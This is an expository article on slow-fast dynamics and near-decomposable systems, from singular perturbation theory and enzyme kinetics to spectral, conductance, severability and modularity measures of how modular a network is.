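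Fenichel's theorem describes the same situation geometrically. The points where g = 0 form the critical manifold, a curve or surface in the space of all possible states. The theorem applies to a bounded piece of this manifold on which no eigenvalue of the fast variables has a real part of zero. For small enough ε, a slow manifold exists within a distance of order ε of that piece. As *Computational singular perturbation method for nonstandard slow-fast systems* (2019) explains, a trajectory that starts on the slow manifold stays on it at least until it reaches the edge, and its motion approaches that of the reduced equation as ε goes to zero. Some texts, including the lecture notes, use "slow manifold" for the critical manifold itself.

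Unlike Tikhonov's theorem, Fenichel's does not require stability. According to *Characterizing Slow Exit and Entrance Points* (2012), the slow manifold has the same stability as the critical manifold, whether that is attracting, repelling or a mixture. Dropping the fast variables is justified only when the slow manifold is attracting, because nearby trajectories move away from the other kinds.

The theory also explains why details of the starting state stop mattering. *Emergent Higher-Order Structure from Fast Adaptive Networks* (2026) notes that the possible starting states near an attracting slow manifold fall into sets called stable fibres. All trajectories that start on one fibre rapidly converge to the same trajectory on the manifold. In Simon's building, a fibre consists, to a good approximation, of all the ways to distribute heat among the cubicles that leave each room's average temperature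 unchanged.

Neither theorem applies where an eigenvalue of the fast variables reaches zero. Suppose ε dy/dt = x − y², while x falls slowly from 1. The fast variable follows √x, but its eigenvalue is −2√x, so it returns to the curve ten times more slowly at x = 0.01 than at x = 1. Once x is below zero there is no equilibrium, and y decreases without bound. *A survey on the blow-up method for fast-slow systems* (2019) covers techniques for analyzing systems near such points.

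### Haken's slaving principle

The physicist Hermann Haken applied adiabatic elimination much more widely. In his article *Synergetics* (1980), he asked whether general principles govern how the parts of a system cooperate to produce large-scale order, whatever the parts are. His main example is the laser. At low power its atoms emit disordered light, as in a lamp, and above a critical power they emit a single ordered wave. The strength of that wave is an order parameter, a slow variable that describes the system as a whole, and the atoms adjust to it. Haken called this "slaving". He stressed that the atoms also produce the wave, so the influence runs both ways.

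Honisch and Friedrich, in *Identification of order parameters and invariant manifolds for stochastic systems from data*, use a standard test case with one order parameter, q, and one variable that follows it, s. Without the random noise that they add, the equations are

dq/dt = aq − qs

ds/dt = −ks + q²

When q is small it grows at a rate of about a. The growth of q increases s, which holds q back. If k is much larger than a, then s is the fast variable, and setting ds/dt to zero gives s ≈ q²/k. The system reduces to one equation:

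dq/dt = aq − q³/k

Let a = 1 and k = 100, with q = 1 and s = 0 at the start. After 0.05 time units, s is already at about 0.01, the value the elimination predicts, while q has grown by only 5 per cent. Later, q levels off at 10 and s at 1. For any positive a and k, the full equations and the reduced one give exactly the same final state but different paths to it.

While q is still small, the slow manifold has the form s = Cq² for some constant C. A trajectory that starts on the manifold stays on it, so the rate of change of Cq², which is 2aCq², must equal the rate given by the second equation, (1 − kC)q². This requires C = 1/(k + 2a). The elimination gives C = 1/k instead, which overestimates s by a fraction 2a/k of its true value. *SINDy on slow manifolds* (2025) derives approximations to slow manifolds from the same requirement that trajectories stay on the manifold.

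Near the final state, the reduced equation predicts that a small disturbance decays at a rate of 2a. In the full system, the decay rates are the negatives of the roots of λ² + kλ + 2ak = 0. The table compares the reduced and full rates as k approaches a. Its last column gives the first overshoot after a small disturbance of q alone, as a percentage of that disturbance.

| k/a | Overestimate of s at small q | True rate of return | Rate in reduced equation | True overshoot |
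|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2.04a | 2a | None |
| 10 | 20% | 2.76a | 2a | None |
| 8 | 25% | 4a | 2a | None |
| 2 | 100% | a | 2a | 16% |
| 1 | 200% | 0.5a | 2a | 30% |

Below k = 8a, the reduced equation is qualitatively wrong as well as inaccurate. The true system oscillates around its final state because s responds too late to changes in q. The reduced equation cannot oscillate, because it assigns a single direction of change to each value of q. It therefore does not reproduce the oscillation at k = 2a, even though s is still nominally the faster variable.

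Haken expected slaving to appear mainly near critical values of external conditions, where an old state becomes unstable. The growth rate *a* passes through zero there, so it is small nearby, and almost everything else in the system is fast by comparison. *Discrete Dynamics of Complex Systems* treats the centre manifold theorem, which concerns systems on the edge of instability, as a special case of the slaving principle. Haken's examples of language and ideology "slaving" their adherents are only analogies, since he gave no equations for them in the article. He also cautioned that the choice of relevant features need not be unique and may depend on the purpose of the research.

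### Enzymes and their substrates

Biochemists were eliminating fast variables long before the general theorems. *A Linear Framework for Time-Scale Separation in Nonlinear Biochemical Systems* calls the approach one of the few conceptual methods for rising above the molecular complexity of living things. The classic case is the reaction scheme of Leonor Michaelis and Maud Menten, in which an enzyme binds a molecule, called the substrate, to form a complex. The complex either separates back into enzyme and substrate or turns the substrate into a product and releases the enzyme.

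Let s be the concentration of free substrate, c the concentration of the complex and e<sub>0</sub> the total concentration of enzyme. With rate constants k<sub>1</sub> for binding, k<sub>−1</sub> for falling apart and k<sub>2</sub> for conversion,

ds/dt = −k<sub>1</sub>(e<sub>0</sub> − c)s + k<sub>−1</sub>c

dc/dt = k<sub>1</sub>(e<sub>0</sub> − c)s − (k<sub>−1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>)c

If the complex is the fast variable, we can set dc/dt to zero and solve for c:

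c = e<sub>0</sub>s/(K<sub>M</sub> + s), where K<sub>M</sub> = (k<sub>−1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>)/k<sub>1</sub>

Substituting this into the first equation gives the Michaelis-Menten law:

ds/dt = −k<sub>2</sub>e<sub>0</sub>s/(K<sub>M</sub> + s)

The constant K<sub>M</sub> is the substrate concentration s at which half of the enzyme is in the complex and the reaction runs at half its maximum speed. A biochemist can therefore predict the reaction without tracking the complex, which may be hard to measure.

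Biochemists have several times revised the condition under which the quasi-steady-state approximation is valid. *Quasi-steady-state approximations derived from the stochastic model of enzyme kinetics* (2017) traces the first version to Laidler, who required much less enzyme than initial substrate. Segel and Slemrod later showed that it is enough for e<sub>0</sub> to be much smaller than the initial substrate concentration plus K<sub>M</sub>. According to *On the quasi-steady-state approximation in an open Michaelis–Menten reaction mechanism* (2021), the condition now almost universally accepted is that e<sub>0</sub> is much smaller than K<sub>M</sub>, whatever the amount of substrate.

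The case of scarce substrate shows why K<sub>M</sub> matters. Free substrate then binds at a rate of k<sub>1</sub>e<sub>0</sub>, and complexes break up at a rate of k<sub>−1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>, which equals k<sub>1</sub>K<sub>M</sub>. If e<sub>0</sub> is a hundredth of K<sub>M</sub>, the complex responds a hundred times faster than the substrate. *The Michaelis–Menten Reaction at Low Substrate Concentrations* finds that the two timescales are about equal when e<sub>0</sub> is close to K<sub>M</sub> and complexes rarely fall apart without forming product. Neither variable follows the other in that case.

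Even the standard condition may be too weak. *Accuracy versus Predominance* (2025) separates two questions that the word "valid" tends to merge, whether the Michaelis-Menten law is accurate and whether it is the leading simplification among the several that may approximate the true behaviour. A small ratio of e<sub>0</sub> to K<sub>M</sub> ensures accuracy but not necessarily predominance, so the paper argues for a stricter condition that covers both.

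The fast variable can also change during a single reaction. In *Data-driven framework for invariant manifold identification in multiscale systems*, Muhammed, Manias and colleagues (2026) simulated the scheme with one set of constants and found that the complex was fast for about the first ten seconds. After that, the substrate was fast and its concentration followed that of the complex. Each division into fast and slow variables therefore holds for only part of the reaction, whereas the blocks in Ando and Simon's theorem are fixed.

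### Near-decomposability as a special case

Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, put Simon's building into the fast-slow form. Their building has two floors with two rooms each, and heat flows easily along a floor and weakly between floors. The linear version is simple enough to write out. Let the heat-flow coefficient be 1 between rooms on the same floor and ε between a room and the one above it. Let D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> be the temperature differences between the two rooms on each floor, and let Δ be the difference between the floors' average temperatures. Then

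dD<sub>1</sub>/dt = −2D<sub>1</sub> + ε(D<sub>2</sub> − D<sub>1</sub>)

dΔ/dt = −2εΔ

and D<sub>2</sub> obeys the mirror image of the first equation. If we count time in units of 1/ε and call the new time T, these become

ε dD<sub>1</sub>/dT = −2D<sub>1</sub> + ε(D<sub>2</sub> − D<sub>1</sub>)

dΔ/dT = −2Δ

This is the general form, with Δ as the slow variable and the differences within floors as the fast ones. The weak coupling now appears as the ratio of the timescales. As ε goes to zero, the solution for the fast variables is D<sub>1</sub> = D<sub>2</sub> = 0, so the critical manifold consists of the states in which every floor is in local equilibrium.

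Bousquet and Slotine's own treatment allows heat flows that are not proportional to temperature differences. It relies on contraction, the property that any two copies of a system started in different states approach each other exponentially. The building as a whole does not contract, because its total heat never changes and two buildings with different totals can never become alike. The differences D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub> and Δ leave out the total, so they can contract.

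The theorem assumes that the fast variables contract for any fixed setting of the slow ones, and that the reduced slow system contracts too. The two contraction rates, together with limits on how strongly the fast and slow variables disturb each other, then determine a critical coupling. If the coupling is below this value, the real system stays within a distance of order ε of the modular approximation after an initial period. This partly answers Cilliers's worry about nonlinear links that cut across a hierarchy. If the blocks contract, the modular approximation remains accurate under weak nonlinear links of a fairly general kind, and the theorem specifies how weak they need to be.

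Bousquet and Slotine illustrate what happens beyond that number with an imagined air-conditioning unit between two rooms on different floors. Its thermostats are wired backwards, so it pushes heat from the cooler room to the warmer one. For one choice of heat-flow functions, the critical coupling is √2/7, or about 0.2. At half this value, the simulated building behaves as the modular approximation predicts. At two and a half times the critical value, it has several equilibria, which the approximation does not predict, and at five times it is often unstable. Coupling below the critical value is sufficient but not necessary for the approximation to hold, so these runs don't locate the exact point where it breaks down.

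The required separation in speed multiplies across levels. If the critical value is 0.2 at each of three boundaries between levels, the fastest level must be about 125 times as fast as the slowest.

Bousquet and Slotine also qualify Simon's claim that blocks affect one another in "only an aggregate way". In general, each fast variable influences other blocks through the value it settles at. Those values combine into one number per block only if the links have a suitable pattern as well as being weak. In the building, one number is enough because all the rooms on a floor settle at the same temperature.

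### Memory and noise

When the separation of timescales is imperfect, the slow variables alone do not determine their own future. The Mori-Zwanzig formalism, named after the physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig, rewrites the equations for any chosen variables without approximation, and the effects of the omitted variables appear as memory and noise terms.

Muhammed and colleagues work through a linear case that needs no advanced mathematics. With most of the constants set to 1, it becomes

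dx/dt = −x + y + noise

dy/dt = x − ky + noise

where k is large if y is fast. We can solve the second equation for y in terms of the past values of x and put the result into the first:

dx/dt = −x(t) + ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>t</sup> e<sup>−k(t−u)</sup> x(u) du + F(t)

The integral is the memory term. Past values of x influenced y, and y still carries some of that influence, which fades at the rate k. The term F contains the random kicks and the unknown starting value of y. To someone who tracks only x, F looks like noise.

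If k is large, the memory is much shorter than the time over which x changes, and the integral is close to x(t)/k. Then x decays at a rate of 1 − 1/k, the same rate we get by setting dy/dt to zero. For k = 100 this gives 0.990, which matches the exact rate to three decimal places. For k = 10 it gives 0.900, and the exact rate is 0.890. For k = 2 it gives 0.5, and the exact rate is 0.38. At k = 2, two systems with the same present x but different histories can also evolve in noticeably different ways.

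The block totals of the four-state chain also have a short memory when c = 0.002, because the patterns that aggregation removes die out within a few steps.

Some noise remains even when the memory is short. If random kicks of unit strength act on both variables, y scatters around x/k with a variance of about 1/(2k). Fitting a straight line to many measurements of x and y averages out this scatter and recovers the slow manifold, y = x/k, to leading order. For nonlinear systems, Zwanzig's version uses the average value of y at each value of x instead of a line.

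The formalism does not determine which variables to use. Applying it to the temperature of a single cubicle, or to an arbitrary combination of cubicle temperatures, also gives an exact equation, but one with a long memory. Good macroscopic variables are those whose equations have short memory and little noise.

### Slow variables without weakly coupled blocks

Weak coupling between blocks is only one source of slow variables. In the enzyme reaction the small number is a ratio of concentrations, and in Haken's laser it is a growth rate near a critical point. *Nonlocal Quantum Phase Transitions* (2026) uses the same mechanism as the laser, eliminating a fast variable because the eigenvalue of its slow partner goes to zero at a critical value. Conservation laws can also produce slow variables, even in systems where every link is strong.

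In a row of 100 cells with a heat-flow coefficient of 1 between all neighbours and no heat lost to the outside, a sharp difference between two adjacent cells fades within about one time unit. A smooth gradient from one end of the row to the other fades at a rate of about 0.001, so it lasts roughly a thousand time units, because heat is conserved and an excess at one end has to travel the length of the row. If each cell also leaks heat to the outside at a rate of 1, the row no longer conserves heat and every rate rises by 1. The slowest pattern then fades at a rate of about 1.001 and the fastest at just under 5, so the rates are no longer widely separated.

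The insulated row is not nearly decomposable under any grouping into equal blocks. If we cut it into blocks of ten cells, unevenness inside a block fades at a rate of about 0.1, but under the aggregate method two neighbouring blocks would exchange heat at a rate of about 0.2, so they would influence each other before they settled. There is also no natural number of slow variables, because the four slowest rates are about 0.001, 0.004, 0.009 and 0.016, with no spectral gap to separate slow from fast. In a perfectly insulated copper rod, for example, the slowest unevenness takes about a quarter of an hour to fade if the rod is one metre long, and about a tenth of a second if it is one centimetre long.

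Fluids work in the same way on a larger scale. The molecules of a liquid interact strongly and constantly, but their collisions conserve mass, momentum and energy. A few quantities, such as density, velocity and temperature, therefore change slowly over long distances, and engineers can predict many flows without tracking individual molecules.

A broken symmetry can also make a variable change slowly. The laws that govern a system may treat all directions alike even though the state it settles into has a particular direction. Haken's example is a thin layer of fluid heated from below, which forms a regular pattern of cells once the temperature difference is large enough. Chance fluctuations determine the pattern's orientation. In a wide, round dish no orientation is favoured, so if something turns the whole pattern slightly, no force turns it back. Its orientation can persist for a long time,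 although each bit of fluid interacts strongly with its neighbours. In an idealised magnet with no preferred axis, the direction of magnetisation changes slowly for the same reason.

A system that a few slow variables describe well may be nearly decomposable, or it may have a conserved quantity, a broken symmetry or a nearby instability. Near decomposability, Simon's condition, is therefore sufficient but not necessary for simple macroscopic behaviour.

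### Finding slow variables from data

All these methods start from known equations, but Honisch and Friedrich tried to find the order parameter from recorded measurements. In one method, they searched for the combination of variables that drifts most slowly on average. In the other, they searched for the combination with the highest information entropy, assuming that the order parameter varies more widely than the variable that follows it. Both methods came close to the right direction in a noisy version of Haken's equations, and the average drift they measured for q matched aq − q³/k.

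Muhammed and colleagues automate more of the process. Their method first fits equations to the measurements using SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which chooses a few terms from a library of candidates. It then computes the eigenvalues of those equations along the path, uses them to decide which variables are fast and when they have settled, and fits the fast variables as functions of the slow ones. In a two-variable linear test, the correct reduced equation had a decay rate of 1.0025 and the method found 1.0030. In a model of bacterial film growth, the fitted slow manifold included the small correction that the simplest elimination misses.

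The method gave mixed results on poorer data. In the linear test, the estimated decay rate was 0.994 with 30 measurements instead of 500, but 1.135 with 5 per cent noise added as well. In a five-variable model of a drug binding to its target, the method worked on complete data but could not reliably separate fast from slow when the data were sparse and noisy. All the data came from simulations, and the method assumes that every variable is measured. If one is missing, the remaining variables already have the kind of memory that Mori and Zwanzig described.

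The method also labels each measured variable as fast or slow. In a building, the fast pattern on each floor is the temperature difference between rooms, which involves both thermometers equally, so neither reading is the fast variable. Until the floor has settled, the slow variable is the average of the two readings. A method has to construct that average from several measurements, as Honisch and Friedrich's search over combinations can.

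## Measuring how nearly decomposable a system is

Simon offered no scale for near-decomposability, and the aggregation theorem requires only that the coupling be weak enough. Later researchers have measured it in two ways. Dynamical measures are based on how a system changes over time, such as how long it stays in one block or how soon that block settles internally. Structural measures use only the pattern and strength of the links. They are easier to compute for a large network, but a system can score highly on them without behaving as Simon's theory predicts.

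### Counting the slow patterns

At each step of a Markov chain, a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a fraction 1 − λ, called its decay rate. In the four-state example with c = 0.002, the decay rates are 0 for the equilibrium, 0.002 for the difference between the blocks, and 0.500 and 0.502 for the differences inside them. The spectral gap lies between 0.002 and 0.500, a ratio of about 250, so the blocks settle internally about 250 times faster than they exchange probability. The ratio drops to about 26 when c = 0.02 and to about 4 when c = 0.2.

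The gap also suggests how many blocks a system has, since N weakly coupled blocks produce N decay rates near zero, including the equilibrium's rate of zero. In Courtois's eight-state matrix, the rates begin 0, 0.0002, 0.0015 and 0.25. The largest jump, a factor of more than 160, comes after the third rate and points to three blocks. A smaller jump, a factor of about 7, comes after the second rate and corresponds to the coarser description of the system as two units.

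To find the blocks, a program can use the slow patterns as coordinates. In the four-state example, the slow pattern is positive on A1 and A2 and negative on B1 and B2, so its sign alone identifies the blocks. With k slow patterns, each state has k coordinates, and the program groups states whose coordinates point in similar directions. Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011) gave this practice a theoretical basis in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, where they proved that a network has k decay rates close to zero if and only if it contains k separate groups of nodes, each only weakly linked to the rest.

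They also partly justified estimating the number of blocks from the largest jump in the rates. If the rates rise steeply enough between the 2k-th and the 4k-th, the network contains k separate groups, and the guarantee on how isolated they are does not weaken as k grows. This is half the number of groups that the position of the jump would suggest. Some systems, like the insulated row of 100 cells, have no clear jump.

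Sledge and Príncipe (2019), in *Reduction of Markov Chains using a Value-of-Information-Based Approach*, group states by how similar their transition probabilities are and choose the number of groups without looking for a gap. One parameter controls how much detail the small chain keeps. As this parameter rises, new groups appear at critical values, so a user has only a finite number of cases to compare. They also derive a preferred value of the parameter, meant to prevent groups that only fit noise.

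### Conductance and Cheeger's inequality

The conductance of a group of states is the weight of the links that leave the group, divided by the total weight of the links attached to its members. For a Markov chain in equilibrium, this is the chance that a system in the group leaves at the next step. In the four-state example, it equals the aggregate crossing probability, c/2.

Cheeger's inequality connects conductance with the slowest decay rate. Let d be that rate, leaving out the equilibrium's zero. Let φ be the smallest number for which the system has two separate groups that both have conductance of at most φ. Then

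d/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2d)

The four-state example satisfies it at every strength of coupling:

| c | d/2 | Conductance φ | √(2d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000996 | 0.001 | 0.063 |
| 0.02 | 0.0096 | 0.01 | 0.196 |
| 0.2 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.51 |

The conductance is close to the lower limit when the coupling is weak, and the upper limit is many times too high. Suppose instead that 100 states form a ring, and at each step the system moves to each neighbouring state with probability 0.25 and otherwise stays where it is. The slowest decay rate is 0.00099, almost the same as in the four-state example with c = 0.001. But the best cut divides the ring into two halves, each with conductance 0.01, twenty times that of the four-state blocks. The four-state system changes slowly because of a bottleneck, while the ring has no bottleneck and changes slowly because probability has a long way to travel.

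The third decay rate distinguishes the two cases. *Improved Cheeger's Inequality* (Kwok, Lau and colleagues, 2013) proves that conductance is at most a constant multiple of d/√d<sub>3</sub>, where d<sub>3</sub> is the third rate. In the four-state example, d<sub>3</sub> is 0.5, so d/√d<sub>3</sub> is about 0.0014 and the conductance must be small. In the ring, d<sub>3</sub> equals d, and d/√d<sub>3</sub> is about 0.031. A slow rate followed by a large gap is therefore much better evidence of weakly coupled blocks than a slow rate alone.

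For k groups, Lee and colleagues bounded the conductance by a multiple of k²√d<sub>k</sub>, where d<sub>k</sub> is the k-th rate, which is a weak guarantee when k is large. Li (2026), in *A sharp higher-order Cheeger inequality*, replaced k² with the square root of log(k + 1) and showed that no factor that grows more slowly with k works for all networks. With a hundred groups, the factor falls from 10,000 to about 2, though both bounds contain unspecified constants. The groups need not include every state, so many states may belong to no block. These inequalities assume that links run equally in both directions, so they do not cover the version of the four-state example with one-way doors.

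### Cohesiveness

Courtois's cohesiveness is the long-run chance per step of staying in a block. It equals the largest eigenvalue of the part of the transition matrix that describes moves within the block. For block A, it is 0.9990 when c = 0.002 and 0.919 when c = 0.2.

The calculation can be skipped if the chance of staying in a block is similar from every state. Courtois showed that cohesiveness is a weighted average of these chances, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. In his analysis, a system is nearly completely decomposable if, from every state, it is much more likely to stay in its current block than to leave. He used this test on networks of queues in computers, where a designer knows the speed of each device and how often jobs move between devices but would find it hard to compute eigenvalues for every combination of queue lengths.

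A block can be highly cohesive and still settle slowly. Suppose we replace each block of the four-state example with a ring of 100 states like the one above, and connect the rings with a single link of probability 0.25, as strong as any link inside them. Each ring then has a cohesiveness of about 0.9998, higher than block A's at c = 0.002. But unevenness inside a ring takes about a thousand steps to fade, compared with about two inside block A.

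Comparing cohesiveness with conductance shows the problem. A ring's conductance is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, which is the probability per step that a system at equilibrium in the ring leaves it. Once the system has stayed in the ring for a long time, that probability is only 0.0002, because the system is probably far from the exit. For block A the two probabilities agree to within 1 per cent, since switching inside the block keeps returning the system to A1.

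Askarian, Xu and Faragó (2018), in *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate*, measure how much the chance of crossing to another block varies among the states of one block. The largest such difference is ε, and a chain with ε = 0 is exactly lumpable. They prove a bound on how fast the block totals approach equilibrium when ε is small. In the four-state example, ε = c, but the bound does not apply at any value of c because one of its conditions always narrowly fails. The measure suits blocks whose states have similar links to other blocks.

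### Severability

Yu and colleagues define a block's severability as the average of two quantities, retention and mixing. Both describe a random walker that starts at a random state of the block and moves for t steps. Retention is the probability that the walker has not left the block by then. Mixing measures how little the walker's position depends on where it started, assuming that it stayed. Mixing is 1 if walkers from every starting state have the same distribution over the block, and lower the more their distributions differ.

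Retention falls with time and mixing rises, so severability peaks when the block behaves most like a single unit. In the four-state example with c = 0.002, block A's severability peaks at 0.995 after 8 steps, when retention is 0.992 and mixing is 0.998. With c = 0.02 the peak is 0.968 after 5 steps, and with c = 0.2 it is 0.863 after 2. For the ring of 100 states with a door, a rough calculation gives a peak of only about 0.7, after more than a thousand steps, because many walkers leave before the rest have spread around the ring.

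The peak severability also limits the error of the aggregate description. Yu and colleagues prove that one can ignore the block's effect on its surroundings until the peak, and represent the block by a single state at all times, with an error in each case of at most a constant multiple of 1 minus the peak severability. The constant depends on the number of states in the block, so a severability of 0.8 does not by itself mean an error of 20 per cent.

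Yu and colleagues tested the method on RTS96, a standard model of an electric power network that consists of three copies of a smaller network joined by a few extra links. The voltage at each point oscillates according to nonlinear equations. At t = 64 the three copies have severabilities of 0.753, 0.753 and 0.807, while the two parts of an arbitrary division into connected parts have severabilities of 0.611 and 0.646. Simulations showed a clearer difference. When Yu and colleagues replaced one of the copies with a single state, the rest of the network behaved almost as before. When they did the same to one of the arbitrary parts, the behaviour of the rest changed greatly. The simulations are more direct evidence than the severabilities because they test the aggregate description on the full nonlinear model.

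Severability can also identify blocks that are not dense clusters. Yu and colleagues built a ring whose members are themselves small rings, with links of weight 2 inside the small rings and weight 1 between them. The method recovered the small rings for times from 3 to just under 10. In a diagram of the chemical reactions around citrate, it found the Krebs cycle, the loop of reactions by which cells extract energy from food. Most community-detection methods miss this loop because its members have few links to one another. These loops are shorter than the ring of 100 states, so a walker gets around them before it is likely to escape.

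The method examines one group at a time, so a state may belong to several groups or to none. In a network of word associations collected from volunteers, "nature" belongs to five groups that reflect different contexts. When the method was used to segment an image of stained neurons, cropping the image changed only the segments at its edges. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that, because the method is local, it cannot find structure that exists only at the level of the whole network. The user also has to choose a time or scan a range of times.

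### The modularity score

Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced the modularity score in 2004, and it became the basis of the most widely used programs for finding groups in networks. It needs no times or transition probabilities, only the links. Let L be the total weight of the links, l<sub>s</sub> the weight inside group s, and d<sub>s</sub> the total weight attached to members of group s, with links inside the group counted twice. Then

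Q = Σ<sub>s</sub> [ l<sub>s</sub>/L − (d<sub>s</sub>/2L)² ]

This Q is a single number, unrelated to Courtois's transition matrix Q. The first term is the share of link weight inside the group. The second is the share expected if each node kept its total link weight but its links were placed at random.

In the four-state example, each block has an internal link of weight 0.25 and the door has weight c. The self-loops, which record the chance of staying put, are left out. The total weight is 0.5 + c, the share inside blocks is 0.5/(0.5 + c), and the expected share is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. Therefore

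Q = 0.5/(0.5 + c) − 0.5

The score is 0.496 for c = 0.002, 0.462 for c = 0.02 and 0.214 for c = 0.2. The table lists these scores alongside the dynamical measures and also includes the two rings of 100 states, with each ring as one group.

| System | Q | Conductance | Cohesiveness | Peak severability | Fast rate ÷ slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states, c = 0.002 | 0.496 | 0.001 | 0.9990 | 0.995 | 250 |
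| Four states, c = 0.02 | 0.462 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.968 | 26 |
| Four states, c = 0.2 | 0.214 | 0.1 | 0.919 | 0.863 | 4 |
| Two rings, c = 0.25 | 0.495 | 0.0025 | 0.9998 | about 0.7 | 4 |

Q barely changes between the first two rows, although the separation of timescales shrinks tenfold. This is because Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/k for a division into k groups, as the survey *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) explains. Two perfectly separate blocks score 0.5 and ten score 0.9. A difference in Q between two systems may therefore reflect the number of blocks more than the strength of the coupling.

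The rings have almost the same Q as the four-state example at its weakest coupling, but their ratio of rates is about 4 instead of 250. Each ring has 100 links inside and one leading out, so nearly all the link weight is internal. Q depends on how much weight is inside a group, not on how quickly the group settles. A high Q therefore doesn't guarantee the fast local equilibrium needed to describe each block with one aggregate variable.

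Programs that maximise Q would split the rings anyway, because cutting each ring into seven arcs of about 14 states raises the score to about 0.85. The arcs are worse blocks than the rings, because each exchanges probability with its neighbours faster than it settles internally. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that the best division of a plain ring of S nodes scores 1 − 2/√S. For 100 nodes that is 0.8, although a ring has no natural places to cut it. *Markov dynamics as a zooming lens for multiscale community detection* (2011) describes the tendency to split long, sparse groups as a "field-of-view limit", a maximum width beyond which a method splits a group.

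One remedy is to score a division by its stability, defined in *Stability of graph communities across time scales* (2008). Stability compares the chance that a random walker is in its starting group after a chosen number of steps with the chance expected at random. The most useful divisions keep the highest score over a long range of times. *Flow-based Community Detection in Hypergraphs* (2021) points out that for very short times, stability reduces, up to a constant, to a version of Q with an adjustable parameter. Q thus roughly reflects the dynamics at the shortest timescale, and longer times usually give fewer and larger groups.

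A single walking time can be too short for one part of a network and too long for another. *Variable Markov dynamics as a multi-focal lens to map multi-scale complex networks* (2022) uses a test network of two dense clusters joined by a chain. With one walking time for the whole network, the method keeps the chain in one piece only if its length is below 7. A longer time keeps longer chains whole but merges small clusters. The paper proposes letting the walking time vary across the network.

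### Faults in the score's results

Maximising Q can also miss small blocks. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, studied a ring of 30 groups of five nodes. All five nodes in a group are linked to each other, and one link joins each group to the next. Dividing the network into these 30 groups gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888, so maximising Q gives 15 groups instead of 30.

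Merging two groups raises Q if the number of links between them is greater than the number expected at random, d<sub>i</sub>d<sub>j</sub>/2L. Each five-node group has 10 internal links and two link-ends that lead outside, so its d is 2 × 10 + 2 = 22. The whole ring has 330 links, so the expected number of links between two neighbours is 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73. Neighbours actually share one link, so merging them raises Q. With fewer than 22 groups in the ring, the expected number would be above 1 and merging would lower Q.

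Adding distant groups therefore changes the answer for two neighbouring groups, even though neither group nor the link between them has changed. In general, two groups joined to each other and to the rest by single links become indistinguishable when each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links. Groups with more links to the outside can be hidden at much larger sizes. Retention and mixing don't have this problem because they depend only on the links that start inside the group.

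In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) trace modularity's resolution limit to the assumption that a link from one group could lead anywhere in the network. In real networks, most nodes can link to only a small part of the whole. When they kept the total weight of each group's outside links but spread it evenly over all the other groups, the resolution limit disappeared.

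The problem persists in current programs. *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities* (2026) reports that a standard method failed on a ring of 50 five-node groups unless the user raised a resolution parameter from its default of 1 to between 5 and 40. A new method found the groups at the default setting, but only when the user limited group size to between two and eight members. Both fixes require the user to know something about the groups in advance.

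High values of Q also occur in networks with no planned structure. Guimerà and colleagues considered 200 nodes in which each pair has a link with probability 0.02. Dividing the nodes at random into seven groups would put about 8 links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically has about 36 links inside each group, which gives a Q of about 0.49. Fortunato and Barthélemy note that researchers usually take a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of real groups.

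McDiarmid and Skerman collect proved results of this kind. In a large random network where every node has exactly three links, the best Q is almost certainly between 0.667 and 0.790. Yet a theorem of Joel Friedman implies that a random walk on such a network almost always has a second eigenvalue of at most about 0.943, so its relaxation time is under 20 steps even with a million nodes. The network has no slow patterns, and aggregate variables would not help to predict it. As random networks become denser, the best Q falls roughly in proportion to 1 over the square root of the average number of links per node.

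Inferring a long-lasting pattern from a high Q is safer than the reverse. A network's highest Q is never greater than the largest absolute value among its random walk's eigenvalues, excluding the equilibrium's eigenvalue of 1. A Q of 0.99 therefore implies that some pattern lasts a long time, although that pattern may flip sign at each step.

Missing data can raise the score too. A network in which every pair of nodes is linked has a best Q of 0, but if a researcher observes only a random sample of its links, about one per node, the best Q of the observed network is close to 1. McDiarmid and Skerman show that the score of a sample is reliable if the average number of observed links per node is large enough.

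Even when the highest-scoring division is the right one, many others score almost as well. Good and colleagues calculate that in a network of 20 similar groups, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005. Merging groups can produce at least 2<sup>19</sup> divisions, or about half a million, and far more if the groups have many links among them. In three real metabolic networks, high-scoring divisions differed in the sizes of their groups and in the members of the largest ones. One link can also change the best division. If two equal groups are isolated except for a single link between them, the best division may merge them, but it separates them again if that link is removed as an error in the data. The score is much more stable, since removing one link out of L changes it by less than 2/L.

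These near-ties are a serious problem for measuring near-decomposability. Two blocks merged into one still need two aggregate variables until they have reached equilibrium with each other, even if merging them barely lowers Q. A researcher who finds groups with Q can check them by calculating their retention and mixing.

### A method built on Simon's hierarchy

Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, starts from Simon's claim that the strongest interactions form the lowest level of a hierarchy and weaker ones form the levels above it. The method sorts a network's links into classes by strength and groups nodes connected by the strongest class into first-level subnetworks. It then treats each subnetwork as a single node and repeats the grouping with the next-strongest class until all the nodes are joined. This produces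 a full hierarchy, whereas the spectral gap and Q assess one division at a time.

Yang applied the method to 139 industries in Guangdong province, China. The strength of a link is the amount of one industry's product that another needs for each unit of its own output. After several trials, Yang set the boundaries between classes at 0.3, 0.19, 0.1 and 0.06. The strongest class produced 12 subnetworks that together contain 41 industries, and the remaining industries joined at higher levels.

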